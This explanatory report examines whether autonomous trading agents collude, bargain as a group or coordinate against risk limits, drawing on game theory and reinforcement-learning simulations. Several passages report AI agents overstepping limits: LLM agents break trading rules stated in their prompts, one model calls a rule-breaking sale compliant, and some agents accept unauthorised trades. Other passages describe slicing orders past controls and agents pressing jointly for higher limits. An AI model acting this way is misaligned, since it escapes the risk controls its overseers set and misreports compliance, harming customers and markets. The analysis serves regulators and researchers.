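# Collusion and Collective Bargaining Among Autonomous Trading Agents, and Whether They Could Coordinate Against Risk Limits

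## Trading agents, risk limits and the kinds of coordination

An autonomous trading agent is a computer program that chooses and places trades in a financial market without a person approving each one. Professional trading without computer algorithms is now an exception, according to ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), guidance from the European Union's securities regulator. Trading programs therefore often trade with each other, and the same two may do so thousands of times a day. Economists and regulators have begun to ask whether they could come to act as a group, for instance by keeping the gap between buying and selling prices wide at everyone else's expense, and whether such a group could defeat the limits that people put on each member.

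In this report, a trading agent is a system that both decides on a trade and sends the order. The EU's legal category of algorithmic trading is wider. It includes any trade where a computer sets even one feature of the order, such as its price, timing or size, even if a human trader approves it.

### Three kinds of agent

The oldest kind of trading agent follows fixed rules. A programmer writes, say, "buy when the average price of the last ten days rises above the average of the last fifty", and the program follows that rule until somebody changes the code. Anyone who reads the code can work out what it will do.

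A reinforcement-learning (RL) agent starts without a strategy. It tries actions, receives a reward after each one (usually the profit), and shifts towards the actions that earned more. The designer picks the reward and decides what the agent can observe, but nobody writes the strategy, which is stored as a large set of numbers in a table or a neural network. If other agents are trading in the market where it learns, it also learns how they react to it, and so could learn to collude without anyone programming it to.

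A language-model agent uses a large language model (LLM) to read prices, news and company filings and make trading decisions. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) adopts Ding and colleagues' definition of such an agent as an autonomous system that applies a language model's reasoning to tasks such as market prediction and risk assessment. Some designs copy a trading firm, with separate models acting as analyst, trader and risk manager that debate before an order is placed.

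Aldridge (2026) writes in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* that older algorithms automated the execution of human decisions, while RL and LLM agents automate the decisions themselves. ESMA describes firms that combine the two, using reinforcement learning or generative AI to produce a trading signal and a conventional algorithm to turn it into orders.

The change matters for oversight because existing controls on algorithms assume that the decision logic is written down, that the firm's books hold the system's state, and that the same inputs give the same decision. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Agent Observability in Finance* that LLM agents break all three assumptions. In one experiment they review, the most capable models repeated their decisions on identical inputs between 50 and 96 percent of the time.

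### One small trade

Suppose a share will turn out to be worth either $101 or $99, with even odds. A market maker, a trader who quotes prices at which it will buy and sell, does not know which. It receives orders to buy or sell 1,000 shares each. One order in twenty comes from an informed trader, who knows the true value from its data or model. The rest come from noise traders, who buy as often as they sell and for reasons unrelated to the value. For example, a pension fund might sell to pay its pensioners, or a household might invest its savings.

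If the market maker quoted $100 for both buying and selling, it would break even against the noise traders and lose a dollar a share to every informed one. So it has to ask what an order implies. A buy order lifts the odds that the share is worth $101 from 50 percent to 52.5 percent, because informed traders buy only in that case. The expected value is then

0.525 × $101 + 0.475 × $99 = $100.05,

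and this is the lowest price at which the market maker can sell without expecting a loss. The same reasoning gives $99.95 as the most it can pay. The gap of ten cents is the spread. It exists here purely because some customers know more than the market maker does, which is the idea of a model that Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom published in 1985.

An informed agent learns that the value is $101 and sends three buy orders. The first fills at $100.05. Seeing a buyer, the market maker raises its estimate and asks about $100.10 for the next 1,000 shares, then about $100.15. The agent's own buying has moved the price against it, an effect called price impact. This costs the agent $150 compared with buying everything at the first price, leaving a profit of $2,700. The impact is that small because of the noise traders. If half of all orders came from informed traders, the market maker would have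 to ask $100.50 for the first lot. An informed trader therefore wants its orders to be hard to distinguish from those of noise traders, a situation that Albert Kyle modelled, also in 1985.

Another role is the execution agent, which carries out someone else's large order, such as a fund's instruction to sell 200,000 shares. It splits this "parent" order into many small "child" orders over the day to limit the price impact. These orders contain no information about the share's value, so to the market maker they are noise.

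Any kind of agent can fill any role, and agents in each role can gain by coordinating. Two informed agents face less price impact if both trade less aggressively. Two market makers can make a profit if neither undercuts a twenty-cent spread. Execution agents do better when their orders don't interfere with one another.

### What holds an agent back

A risk limit is a bound people set on what an agent may hold, lose or do. A position limit, for example, caps its holdings, and a stop-loss closes a position after a given loss. Conduct rules are the legal and exchange rules on behaviour. Whether an agent can break any of these depends mostly on where the rule is enforced.

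Some limits sit in separate software between the agent and the exchange. In 2010 the SEC, the US securities regulator, adopted its Market Access Rule, which requires brokers to stop any order above preset credit or capital thresholds before it reaches the market. The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) explains that the rule covers automated orders and market makers' quotes, and that the broker must keep direct and exclusive control of the software. EU rules specify price collars, caps on the value and volume of an order, a cap on the number of messages, and a limit on repeated execution of a strategy. ESMA distinguishes hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, from soft blocks, which are warnings the trader can dismiss. Firms must also have a kill switch that cancels an agent's orders and stops it trading.

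An agent cannot get an order past a working hard block that covers it, because the software rejects the order. ESMA warns, however, that a blocked order can be sliced into pieces that each pass, and it tells firms to check the running total as well. People create most of the gaps in these controls, though. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a list of inspection findings from the body that oversees US brokers, describes firms that set thresholds at unreasonable levels, left whole types of order out of their checks, or ran several control systems without adding up the totals. A broker's limits also apply only to orders that pass through that broker, so they do not cap the combined position of two agents that trade through different brokers.

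Other limits exist only as instructions in an LLM agent's prompt, and the agent can break them. In *ReguSim*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) put current models in a simulated market, stated the trading rules in the prompt and added a software gate to check the agent's orders. The gate stopped the orders that broke a market rule, which made up 8.0 percent of those submitted by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 11.5 percent by Anthropic's Claude Fable and 11.8 percent by Kimi K3, a Chinese model. These rates are an imperfect measure of disobedience, because some checks used account details that the prompt left out and some prompts urged the agent to maximise profit. In one clearer case, an older DeepSeek model noted that the share had risen 15.4 percent, beyond the 10 percent daily band, then submitted a sale at that price and declared it compliant.

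Ren and colleagues report a more direct comparison, which used 36 attempts to make an agent trade without authority. An agent with no safeguards accepted all 36, an agent with the rules in its prompt accepted 20, and a design that left authorisation to separate software accepted none.

An RL agent does not read instructions, but its designer can build a risk limit into the reward by penalizing the agent for exceeding it. An agent that has learned well will still exceed the limit whenever the expected profit from doing so is larger than the penalty.

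Conduct rules are harder to enforce by checking orders in advance. Spoofing means placing large orders that the trader intends to cancel, to give a false picture of demand. Wash trading means buying from oneself to fake activity, and marking the close means trading in the final moments of the day to shift the closing price. An agent can do all of this, because a single order in a spoofing scheme looks like any other order. What makes it an offence is the pattern of orders, and often their purpose. Firms and regulators therefore look for it afterwards in the trading records, and the penalties fall on people and companies. The ban on fixing prices with competitors is enforced in the same way. A few conduct rules can be checked in advance, such as a ban on a customer trading certain securities.

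Finally, some measures stop the whole market. Before 3:25 p.m., US exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7 percent in a day, and again if it falls 13 percent. A 20 percent fall ends trading for the day. *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, a US government guide for investors, also describes price bands for single shares, which are based on the average price over the previous five minutes. Agents cannot trade during a halt, but they can trigger one by all selling at once.

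### Five things that look alike

Two market-making agents, A and B, might both quote a spread of twenty cents in the share from the example above, even though competition would hold it at ten. An outsider who sees only the quotes cannot tell why.

The agents may agree explicitly, as when A proposes to B that neither go below twenty cents and B accepts. LLM agents can do this in ordinary language. They can also write a contract, which *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) describes as an external record of the agreement that every agent can see and sign off on.

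Bargaining is a different activity, although it can end in an agreement. Suppose A is now an execution agent that needs 50,000 bonds and B is a dealer's agent that owns them. B asks $100.40, A offers $100.10, and after a few rounds they settle at $100.22. The offers, concessions and acceptances directly decide the terms and how the two sides split the gain, as *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) points out about agents in procurement. There is nothing improper about this, but bargaining becomes collusion when rivals on the same side of the market bargain over how to treat everyone else.

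In tacit collusion, the agents exchange no messages. A and B both quote a spread of twenty cents. A tries fourteen and takes most of the business for a few minutes. B responds by dropping to ten and stays there for an hour, so A earns less than if it had stayed at twenty. Then both drift back to twenty. The expectation of punishment, which economists call enforcement, keeps the spread wide. A learning agent in *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023), which concerns the pricing of goods, responded this way, cutting its price after a rival's cut and generally raising it after a rival's increase.

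A shared learned habit produces the same twenty-cent spread without any threat of punishment. Both agents lost money on narrow quotes during a turbulent stretch of their training, and both stopped trying them. If somebody forces A down to fourteen cents, B does nothing. A could have taken B's customers at any time, but its training never led it to try. According to Aldridge, Dou and colleagues found both mechanisms in simulated markets in 2025 and called the habit "artificial stupidity". Aldridge connects it to a 1993 result by Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder, which showed that traders who bid at random, barred only from making a loss, still bring a market close to full efficiency. That result relies on the traders' errors being independent, and agents with similar training data or the same underlying model may well make the same errors.

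Herding means many agents trading the same way at the same time, whether or not any of them intends it. Suppose LLM agents at two different funds read the same headline about a bank and sell its shares within the same second. Each gets a worse price than it would have alone, because the other's selling also pushes the price down. The concern is market stability, and the Bank of England has warned that such correlated positions could amplify a shock.

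The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. Cutting the message channel between A and B would end an explicit agreement but leave tacit collusion untouched. Replacing B with a differently trained model might stop herding that comes from a shared habit, but the new model can also learn to punish. Not all coordination is harmful. The Cooperative AI Foundation studies risks among many AI systems, and its *New Report* uses "collusion" to mean cooperation that is undesirable in its setting, giving markets as the example. It is undesirable here because customers pay twenty cents when they would pay ten under competition.

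Here, "collective bargaining" means that agents act as a group towards someone outside the group, and the term is not meant in its labour-law sense. The outsider may be a counterparty, as when several dealers' agents all refuse to sell a bond to a pension fund below the same price, or the people who set the agents' limits. Brokers sometimes raise limits on request. FINRA describes temporary increases in credit thresholds, and faults firms that lack adequate procedures for approving them or for restoring the old level afterwards. If every agent on a desk requested an increase in the same week, citing the same missed profits, the risk manager would face joint pressure, whether or not the agents had exchanged messages.

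That leaves two questions. Do trading agents coordinate with one another, in any of these senses? And could they coordinate against their limits?

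## Theory: when collusion and bargaining among traders can last

Most theory on collusion among informed traders starts from the small market model in Kyle (1985), *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*. The model is simple enough that we can calculate what two traders would gain by jointly trading less, and what each would then gain by cheating on the other.

### The Kyle market

An asset trades once and then pays out its true value. Let v be the difference between that value and what the public expects. An informed trader learns v and sends an order for x shares, where a negative x means a sale. Noise traders send orders that add up to a random number u, which is zero on average. A market maker sees only the total, y = x + u, and fills it at the price

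p = λy,

where p, like v, counts from the public's expectation. The number λ (lambda) is the price impact of one share. The trader earns v − p on each share, so (v − p)x in all.

Because the noise averages out, the trader expects to earn (v − λx)x. This profit is largest at x = v/(2λ), an order that moves the price halfway to the true value. A larger order would earn less because of its price impact.

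In Kyle's model, competition leaves market makers no profit on average, so the price must equal the best estimate of the value given y. If the trader orders βv, that estimate implies λ = β/(β² + 1), in units where the noise and the value each have a standard deviation of 1. The trader maximizes expected profit by choosing β = 1/(2λ). Both equations hold at β = 1 and λ = 0.5, which Kyle proved is the only equilibrium with linear rules.

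Now suppose two traders learn v. Each takes the other's order as given and maximises its expected profit, which for trader 1 is (v − λx₁ − λx₂)x₁. This gives x₁ = (v − λx₂)/(2λ), and by symmetry each trader orders v/(3λ). Under the market maker's rule, λ is then √2/3, or 0.47, and each order is 0.71v. This is the Nash benchmark, where neither trader can do better by changing its own order alone.

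Suppose the two instead maximise their joint profit while λ stays at 0.47. They then act like a single trader and order v/(2λ) in total, which is 0.53v each. Each earns v²/(8λ) instead of v²/(9λ), so the cartel makes 9/8 of the Nash profit.

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, fix λ in this way to get exact benchmarks, and note that the cartel's gain then comes from the market maker. A market maker that recognized the collusion would raise λ to 0.5, because each share of order flow would reflect a larger gap in value. The cartel's advantage would then shrink to about 6 percent and would come from the noise traders.

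This cartel trades less than two competitors would, so agents that collude in this way stay further from their position limits. A tight limit could even help them collude by preventing the larger order that would break the cartel.

### The gain from defecting

Scale the profits so that each trader earns $64 a round, on average, at the Nash benchmark.

| What the two traders do | Orders | Average price | Profit per round |
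|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 0.71v each | 0.67v | $64 each |
| Both hold back | 0.53v each | 0.50v | $72 each |
| One defects | 0.80v and 0.53v | 0.63v | $81 for the defector, $54 for the other |

If the rival orders v/(4λ), the same formula as before gives the defector a best reply of 3v/(8λ), or 0.80v. The cartel would therefore collapse in a market that opened only once. Kyle does not let even a lone trader commit to a strategy in advance, partly because of the "strong incentives informed traders have to cheat".

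Repetition changes this. Suppose the traders see each other's orders after every round, and each holds back until the other defects, then competes forever. A defector gains $9 once and loses $8 in every later round. How the two compare depends on the discount factor δ, which is what a dollar in the next round is worth today, allowing for the chance that no next round comes. Defecting does not pay if

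9 ≤ 8(δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = 8δ/(1 − δ),

which means that δ must be at least 9/17, or about 0.53. The threat is credible because a trader whose rival competes does best by competing too.

This condition is easy to satisfy. A fund that discounts the future at 10 percent a year and trades once a day has a discount factor above 0.999. Impatience is an obstacle mainly when a designer builds it in by giving an RL agent a low discount factor. Later punishment does not deter an agent that values only the current round. Slow detection matters more. If the rival needs ten rounds to notice, the defector collects its $9 ten times, and the threshold discount factor rises to 0.94.

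The 9/17 figure averages over v, but a trader that already knows v can wait to defect until v is far from zero, since the gain from defecting grows with the square of v. In Tran and Yu's market v takes five values, the largest about 1.46 standard deviations from zero. Defecting there gains about $19, and deterring it takes a discount factor of at least 0.71. Less patient traders can still collude partially, because as they restrain their orders less, the gain from defecting falls faster than the benefit of colluding. At a discount factor of 0.3, again averaging over v, two traders could each order nearly 14 percent less than at Nash (the full cartel orders 25 percent less) and still collect about four-fifths of the full cartel's extra profit.

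A cartel with more traders is more valuable but harder to sustain. With n traders, the threshold is (n + 1)²/((n + 1)² + 4n), which is 0.57 for three traders and 0.75 for ten. A cartel of ten would give each member triple the Nash profit, but a member that defected would triple its cartel profit for one round.

### When nobody sees who cheated

The traders discussed so far can see each other's orders, but on an anonymous exchange they would see little more than the price. Green and Porter (1984) analysed a cartel in this position in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*. Each firm sees the market price but not the others' output, so it cannot tell whether a low price means that somebody cheated or that demand was weak. The firms treat any price below a set level as cheating, compete for a time, and then return to restricting output. If the plan works, nobody cheats,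 so every price war results from weak demand and punishes firms that did not cheat. The firms must still carry out the punishment, because a firm that expected to escape it would cheat.

A trader in the Kyle market can work out from the price how far the total order flow was from the plan, but not whether the difference came from a rival's extra order or from noise. By Tran and Yu's calculation, the defection in the table adds only 0.27 shares to the flow when v is 1. The noise has a standard deviation of 1.

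Suppose the traders compete forever once the flow exceeds the plan by more than 1. Noise alone sets off this trigger in 16 percent of rounds, and a defection raises the chance to 23 percent. If no one defected, the cartel would last about six rounds, so its future is worth at most about $50 to each member. A defector gains $9 and adds seven percentage points to its chance of losing that $50, an expected cost of less than $4. More patience would not sustain the cartel, because this calculation already values future dollars as much as present ones.

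A less sensitive trigger works better, but not well enough to prevent defection. If the traders react only to an excess above 3, noise sets off the trigger about once in 740 rounds, and a very patient trader would defect halfway instead of fully. Defecting halfway gains it nearly $7 at an expected cost of about $4. Even higher triggers go off so rarely that they would deter only an almost perfectly patient trader.

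Reducing noise trading in the basic Kyle market does not make defections easier to detect. If noise trading halves, the informed traders halve their orders to stay hidden. Tran and Yu prove that every equilibrium, collusive or not, rescales in this way. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, describe a market in which less noise does make defections easier to detect. They add investors who buy when the price is below its usual level and sell when it is above, ignoring what the price reveals about the asset's value. If there are many of these investors, they largely determine the price impact, so informed traders need not shrink their orders when noise falls.

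Dou and colleagues prove that a price-trigger strategy, in which the traders hold back until they see a suspicious price, can sustain collusion only if these investors matter enough and noise trading is low enough. For example, if these investors kept λ at 0.47 while noise fell to a tenth, the defection above would equal 2.7 standard deviations of noise. A trigger set at 1.5 standard deviations would catch it 88 percent of the time and go off by mistake in 7 percent of rounds.

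Publishing each trader's orders under its name would bring back the easy case with its threshold of 0.53, so anonymity protects competition here.

Frequent trading helps sustain collusion by making the next round worth almost as much as this one, but it also leaves less evidence of cheating in each round. Suppose a defector adds 100 shares an hour, and hourly noise has a standard deviation of 200. The extra orders equal half a standard deviation over an hour, but only a quarter over fifteen minutes (25 shares against 100), because the standard deviation of the noise grows with the square root of time. Waiting to judge the whole hour doesn't solve the problem, since a trader who sees that the total looks safe can cheat in the last few minutes. Yuliy Sannikov and Andrzej Skrzypacz proved in 2007 that collusion among firms that sell goods and watch a noisy price becomes impossible as the firms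 adjust their output more and more often.

### Bargaining between two agents

Two agents that trade directly with each other have to split a gain that neither can get alone. For example, the execution agent that needed 50,000 bonds settled with a dealer's agent at $100.22. If the buyer could have bought the bonds elsewhere for $100.34, and the dealer could have sold them elsewhere for $100.10, any price in between would leave both better off.

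Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, picked out a single answer by listing conditions that a reasonable split should meet. The two should not pass up a deal that both prefer. If their positions are symmetric, they should gain equally. Removing options they would not have chosen should change nothing, and neither should the scale on which each measures its own gains. Only one rule meets all of these conditions: choose the deal that maximises the product of the two gains, counted from what each side gets without a deal. At a price of $100 and c cents, that product is

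(34 − c)(c − 10),

which is largest at c = 22. Each side gains 12 cents a bond, or $6,000. When both sides measure their gains in money, as here, the rule always gives an equal split. A better fallback still improves a side's price: if the buyer found another seller at $100.26, the price would drop to $100.18.

Nash's conditions leave out the haggling, which Ariel Rubinstein modelled in 1982 as a series of alternating offers. Each side can accept the other's offer or reply with its own. Suppose each rejection carries a 10 percent risk that the talks collapse, and let s be the share of the 24 cents that the side making an offer can keep. The other side accepts any share of at least 0.9s, because refusing gives it a 90 percent chance of making the next offer and keeping s. The side making the offer therefore gives up exactly 0.9s, so 1 − s = 0.9s and s is 52.6 percent. The dealer opens at just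 under $100.23, and the buyer accepts at once.

The advantage of going first disappears as the risk in each round shrinks. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, proved that the result then approaches Nash's, whether the pressure to settle comes from a risk of breakdown or from impatience. The more impatient side gets less. Suppose each round of delay reduces the buyer's gain by 20 percent and the dealer's by 10 percent. If the dealer makes the first offer, it gets 71 percent of the 24 cents, and the price is $100.27.

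Suppose two dealers' agents own these bonds, each with the same fallback of $100.10. If they compete, the buyer can use each agent's offer to push down the other's until the price is close to $100.10. If they bargain as one and split the order equally, the price returns to $100.22 and each earns $3,000. But either could offer $100.21, take the whole order and earn $5,500. Collective bargaining therefore depends on the same threat of future competition as the trading cartel. If offers are visible and equal orders arrive every round, it needs a discount factor of at least about 0.45.

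Agents that press together for higher risk limits are in a weaker position. A group's bargaining power depends on what the other side loses without a deal. If the firm refuses and the agents keep trading within the old limits, the firm loses only the extra profit they promised, and it can also replace them. To gain leverage, the agents would have to withhold something, for example by trading less until the firm raises the limits. Each agent would then give up profit, hoping the others would do the same.

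### Dividing the cartel's gain

Traders must agree on how to share the profit before a cartel can last, because each member's share affects how tempted it is to leave. Suppose the two identical traders in the Kyle market split their joint order 45 to 55. The smaller partner earns $64.80 a round, barely more than the $64 it would earn by competing. Defecting would earn it almost $11 more once, then 80 cents less in each later round, so it stays only if its discount factor is at least 0.93. With less than about 44 percent of the order, it would earn more by competing from the start.

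Traders with unequal costs cannot simply split a cartel's profit in half. Suppose agent A trades more cheaply than B, and they would earn $80 and $48 by competing or $144 in total as a cartel. A would refuse an even split, because $72 is less than its competitive profit of $80. Nash's rule gives each agent its competitive profit plus half of the $16 gain, or $88 and $56, but the agents may not know each other's costs. The most profitable plan might be for A to do all the trading and pay B to stay out, but rival firms' agents would rarely have a safe way to make that payment. Fischer and Normann (2019), in *Collusion and bargaining in asymmetric Cournot duopoly*, call maximising joint profit implausible when the players cannot pay each other.

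The need for punishment can also favour the weaker side. *The Relative Efficacy of Price Announcements and Express Communication for Collusion* (Harrington, Hernan Gonzalez and Kujal, 2016) gives an example with two firms, in which a firm that cheats must sell nothing for one round. The firm with more low-cost capacity loses more when it is shut out, so it needs only 40.3 percent of the market to keep colluding, while the high-cost firm needs 50.4 percent. If the punishment is instead permanent competition, the Nash solution in the same market is an equal split.

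Bargaining outcomes are even harder to predict from theory when the parties already deal with each other, as traders in one market do. Busch and Wen (1995) showed in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* that bargaining by alternating offers can then have many equilibria, because what each side earns during the talks depends on how they treat each other. For larger groups, Nash's conditions still give an answer, but according to Rasmusen (2020) in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, no model of the bargaining process has become standard.

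Messages help agents coordinate because one can propose a split, a trigger price and a length of punishment instead of hoping that its rival chooses the same ones. In Harrington and colleagues' experiments, students playing sellers could coordinate through price announcements only when there were two of them with equal costs. Free written chat produced high prices in every group, and it made the most difference when the sellers were unequal or more numerous. Fischer and Normann found that unequal pairs played roughly the Nash benchmark when they could not communicate. When they could, the less efficient firms gained at the expense of the efficient ones, and the standard bargaining solutions predicted the results poorly.

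Learning algorithms may not follow the human pattern. Martin, Normann and colleagues (2025), in *The Spoils of Algorithmic Collusion*, found that their algorithms competed less when the firms were very unequal. Messages between traders can also weaken a cartel. After a defection, both sides would gain by agreeing to skip the punishment, and a trader that expects such a deal has less reason to keep to the cartel's agreement.

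### From equilibrium to behaviour

These results concern equilibria, meaning patterns of behaviour that no trader would want to leave on its own. Competing in every round is always an equilibrium, however patient the traders are. Harrington and colleagues ran experiments because equilibrium theory cannot explain how firms get from competition to collusion. A learning agent also has to try holding back while its rival happens to do the same, and it can learn to punish defection only if it sometimes encounters it.

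Agents can also earn cartel profits when none of them would punish a deviation. If a trader expects its rival to order v/(2λ), the amount the rival would order if it were alone in the market, its best reply is v/(4λ), which is exactly the cartel order. Tran and Yu show that two traders that both make this mistake look like a perfect cartel. With three traders, the same mistake leads each to order nothing.

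Dou and colleagues analyse a more general version, the experience-based equilibrium, in which traders correctly judge the actions they take but may misjudge those they never try. If all of them underrate aggressive trading, they all avoid it, much as the two market makers stopped trying narrow quotes. Such an equilibrium exists at every level of noise, with orders ranging from the cartel's size to just below the Nash level. In their theory, noise lowers the profits of a cartel enforced by price triggers but raises those of traders whose bias comes from an exaggerated fear of noise. Patience helps the cartel but makes no difference to the biased traders.

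## Simulations of informed traders that learn by reinforcement

Collusion can last in theory, but a learning agent would have to discover it by trial and error. To test whether that happens, Dou and colleagues replaced the informed traders in their version of the Kyle market with RL agents, gave the agents no way to communicate, and let them trade for millions of rounds. Across a wide range of markets, the agents learned to trade less aggressively than competing traders would, and earned more as a result. In quiet markets they held back because aggressive trading set off a price war. In noisy markets they held back because of an error in how they learned. As of the latest full version, dated July 2025, Dou and colleagues were revising the paper for the *American Economic Review*.

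### How Q-learning works

The agents use Q-learning, a simple method that underlies many more advanced ones. An agent keeps a table with a row for each situation, or state, that it can be in and a column for each order it can send. Each cell holds a number, Q, that estimates the total profit from sending that order in that state and choosing well afterwards, with later profits discounted. After every round the agent updates one cell:

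new Q(s, x) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, x) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, x′)].

Here s is the state, x the order, π the profit from the round and s′ the next state. The last term takes the largest number in the row for s′. The discount factor is δ, and the learning rate α (alpha) is the weight on the newest experience. Dou and colleagues set α to 0.01 and δ to 0.95.

Take the two traders who earned $72 each when both held back and $64 each when both competed. Suppose an agent's cell for holding back stands at $1,400. It holds back, earns $72, and reaches a state whose best cell is $1,440. The term in square brackets is then 72 + 0.95 × 1,440 = $1,440, so the cell becomes

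0.99 × $1,400 + 0.01 × $1,440 = $1,400.40.

The change is tiny, but if the same outcome keeps recurring, the cell's value rises to $1,440, the present value of earning $72 every round.

A defection earns $81. If it leads to two rounds of competition before both agents hold back again, the next state is worth only about $1,424, and the cell for defecting settles near 81 + 0.95 × 1,424 = $1,434. That is less than the $1,440 for holding back, so the agent holds back. The agent has recorded only that large orders lead to states in which it earns less, and the calculation has no term for a rival or a threat.

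An agent that always chose the order with the largest number in the row would learn little about the other orders, so it sometimes explores by sending a random order. In these simulations, the probability of exploring starts at 100 percent and shrinks towards zero, after which the agent only uses what it has learned.

### The simulated market

The baseline market has two agents. They trade a new asset each round, which pays out at the end of the round, like an option about to expire. Both agents know the exact payout before they order. The payout is one of ten levels around an average of 1, with a standard deviation of 0.94. Each agent also sees the previous round's price and payout, so it can compare the two and react when the price has moved further than usual.

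The agents trade against noise traders and investors who buy when the price is below its usual level and sell when it is above. In most simulations, these investors sell 500 shares for each unit the price rises. The market maker mainly tries to avoid building up inventory and gives only slight weight to pricing the asset correctly. It uses the last 10,000 rounds to estimate how the others behave. Each extra share then moves the price by almost exactly 1/500 (λ ≈ 0.002).

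Each agent chooses among 15 order sizes, from slightly below the cartel order to slightly above the Nash order. With 31 possible levels for the last price, each agent's table has 3,100 rows and 46,500 cells. Each experiment consists of 1,000 runs, and a run ends once neither agent has changed its strategy for a million rounds. The runs took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to finish.

Dou and colleagues measure collusion by

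Δ = (π − π_Nash) / (π_cartel − π_Nash),

which is 0 when the agents earn the Nash profit and 1 when they earn as much as a perfect cartel. The scale is generous to partial collusion, because the first steps away from competition bring most of the gain. Two agents that hold back half as far as a cartel would already score 0.75.

The menu of orders also affects Δ. Its middle lies halfway between competing and colluding, so two agents that picked from it at random would have a Δ of about 0.68. A high Δ is therefore weak evidence that the agents have learned to collude, and the case for collusion depends mostly on tests of how they behave.

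### Price wars in a quiet market

In the quiet baseline, noise trading has a standard deviation of 0.1 shares, while an agent's average order is around 110. The average Δ was about 0.75, and the agents earned about 10 percent more than they would have by competing.

Dou and colleagues explain how two agents, each learning a table of numbers, reach this outcome. At first both agents order at random, and large orders earn the most against a random rival. As exploration fades, both agents therefore trade aggressively, and the values for large orders fall because each agent's orders worsen the price for the other. In states where the last price moved only moderately, these values eventually fall below those for small orders. Both agents then switch to small orders, which keep the price moving moderately and so bring back the same state. The values for small orders rise with every repetition.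 After a large price move, however, aggressive trading still has the highest value, so to an outsider the agents appear to follow a price-trigger strategy.

To test for this, they waited until the agents had settled and then added an unexpected noise order that moved the price against the agents. A shock equal to 0.25 percent of an agent's average order brought no response on average. Shocks of 2.5, 11.5 and 15 percent all led the agents to trade more aggressively in the next round, by similar amounts, and then to react less strongly in the round after. Agents that react only to shocks above a threshold would produce this pattern, whereas agents that adjusted smoothly would react more to larger shocks. When one agent was forced to place a larger order for one round, both agents traded aggressively in the next round and both earned less.

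In the most informative test, the agents could no longer see the last price, and Δ fell to zero. They could still choose the same small orders, so the availability of those orders alone does not explain why the agents chose them when they could see the price.

The price wars are mild, though. To reproduce the agents' average response to the largest shock, Dou and colleagues gave their theoretical traders only a 33 percent chance of reverting to competition after a suspicious price. They chose this and other numbers to fit the simulation, so the close match between theory and agents is partly a result of that fitting. The agents' strategies also fall short of a full equilibrium, although no small change tested numerically would have raised profits. Tran and Yu later examined whether RL agents really enforce a cartel.

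This mechanism needs a market with very little noise. It dominated while the standard deviation of noise stayed below about 3 shares, less than 3 percent of an agent's average order. Returning from the collusive order to the Nash order adds about 16 shares on average, which is easy to detect when the standard deviation is 3 shares but not when it is 20. At 20, nearly all the collusion came from the learning bias.

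### "Artificial stupidity" in a noisy market

In the noisy version, the standard deviation of noise trading is 100 shares. The agents again held back, but they behaved differently under a forced deviation. The agent made to trade more aggressively for one round earned more at its rival's expense, and the rival did not react. The first agent could have kept earning the extra profit, but it returned to its old order because its table assigned the larger order a lower value.

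Dou and colleagues attribute this "artificial stupidity" to agents that correct their mistakes after good luck but rarely after bad luck. Suppose noise traders happen to buy heavily in the same round as the agent. The price jumps, the agent loses money, and it lowers its estimate of how profitable its order was. It then avoids that order, so it rarely finds out that the loss was bad luck. If noise traders sell instead, the agent makes a large profit and raises its estimate. It then keeps sending the order, and the average over those rounds corrects the estimate. Large orders gain or lose more from any surprise in the price, so the agent is more likely to drop them for good. Dou told Fortune that the machines "just believed sub-optimal trading behavior as optimal".

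The size of the effect is easiest to see with an agent that ignores the future, because each cell is then just an average of past profits. Suppose the asset is worth one unit more than usual and the rival orders 146 shares, halfway between the cartel and Nash orders. Matching the rival earns 60.8 on average, and ordering 167 earns 62.5. But noise makes the profit on the larger order vary by 33 from round to round. With a learning rate of 0.01, the cell effectively averages only about 200 tries, which leaves a typical error of 2.4, larger than the 1.7 difference the agent needs to detect. Cutting the learning rate to 0.001 would reduce the error to about 0.7, but the agent would learn more slowly.

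Exploration gives the agent limited opportunity to correct such errors. By the paper's count, random choices alone try each order size about 1.3 million times, but that is only about 430 tries for each order size in each of the 3,100 states. The tries also become rare just as the agent settles on its strategy.

Two agents that learned nothing and settled on arbitrary orders would also have a Δ of about 0.68. The reported profit of about 54 per agent corresponds to a higher Δ, between 0.75 and 0.9, and it rose further as noise increased. This fits the pull towards small orders that the explanation predicts, but part of the measured collusion could still come from the choice of menu.

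Dou and colleagues also report this bias in a third kind of market, where few investors trade against price movements. They say the market maker there concentrates on getting the price right, as in Kyle's original model, and that price triggers fail even if noise is low. The simulation doesn't test this well. Its investors sell five shares per unit of price instead of 500, but by the paper's own pricing formula the market maker's estimate of the value still gets a weight of only 0.4 percent. The agents' orders are also a hundred times smaller than in the baseline, so noise of 0.1 shares disturbs them as much as noise of 10 would there. The lack of price wars may reflect this greater relative noise.

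### What strengthens each kind of collusion

The two mechanisms respond differently when the market or the agents change. The simulations agree with the theory about the effects of noise and patience. This report takes the effects of the learning rate from an earlier version of Dou and colleagues' paper, which describes them in more detail.

| Change | Effect on Δ with price triggers | Effect on Δ with learning bias |
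|---|---|---|
| More noise trading | Falls | Rises |
| More agents (two to nine) | Falls from four agents upwards | Falls |
| More patience (δ from 0.05 to 0.95) | Rises | Hardly changes |
| Higher learning rate | Depends on exploration; agents that explore more need a lower rate | Rises |

As noise increases, profits fall and then rise, because noise weakens one mechanism and strengthens the other. In *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, a paper for a European Central Bank conference, Goldstein (2026) says that the agents collude when noise is low or high, but not at intermediate levels.

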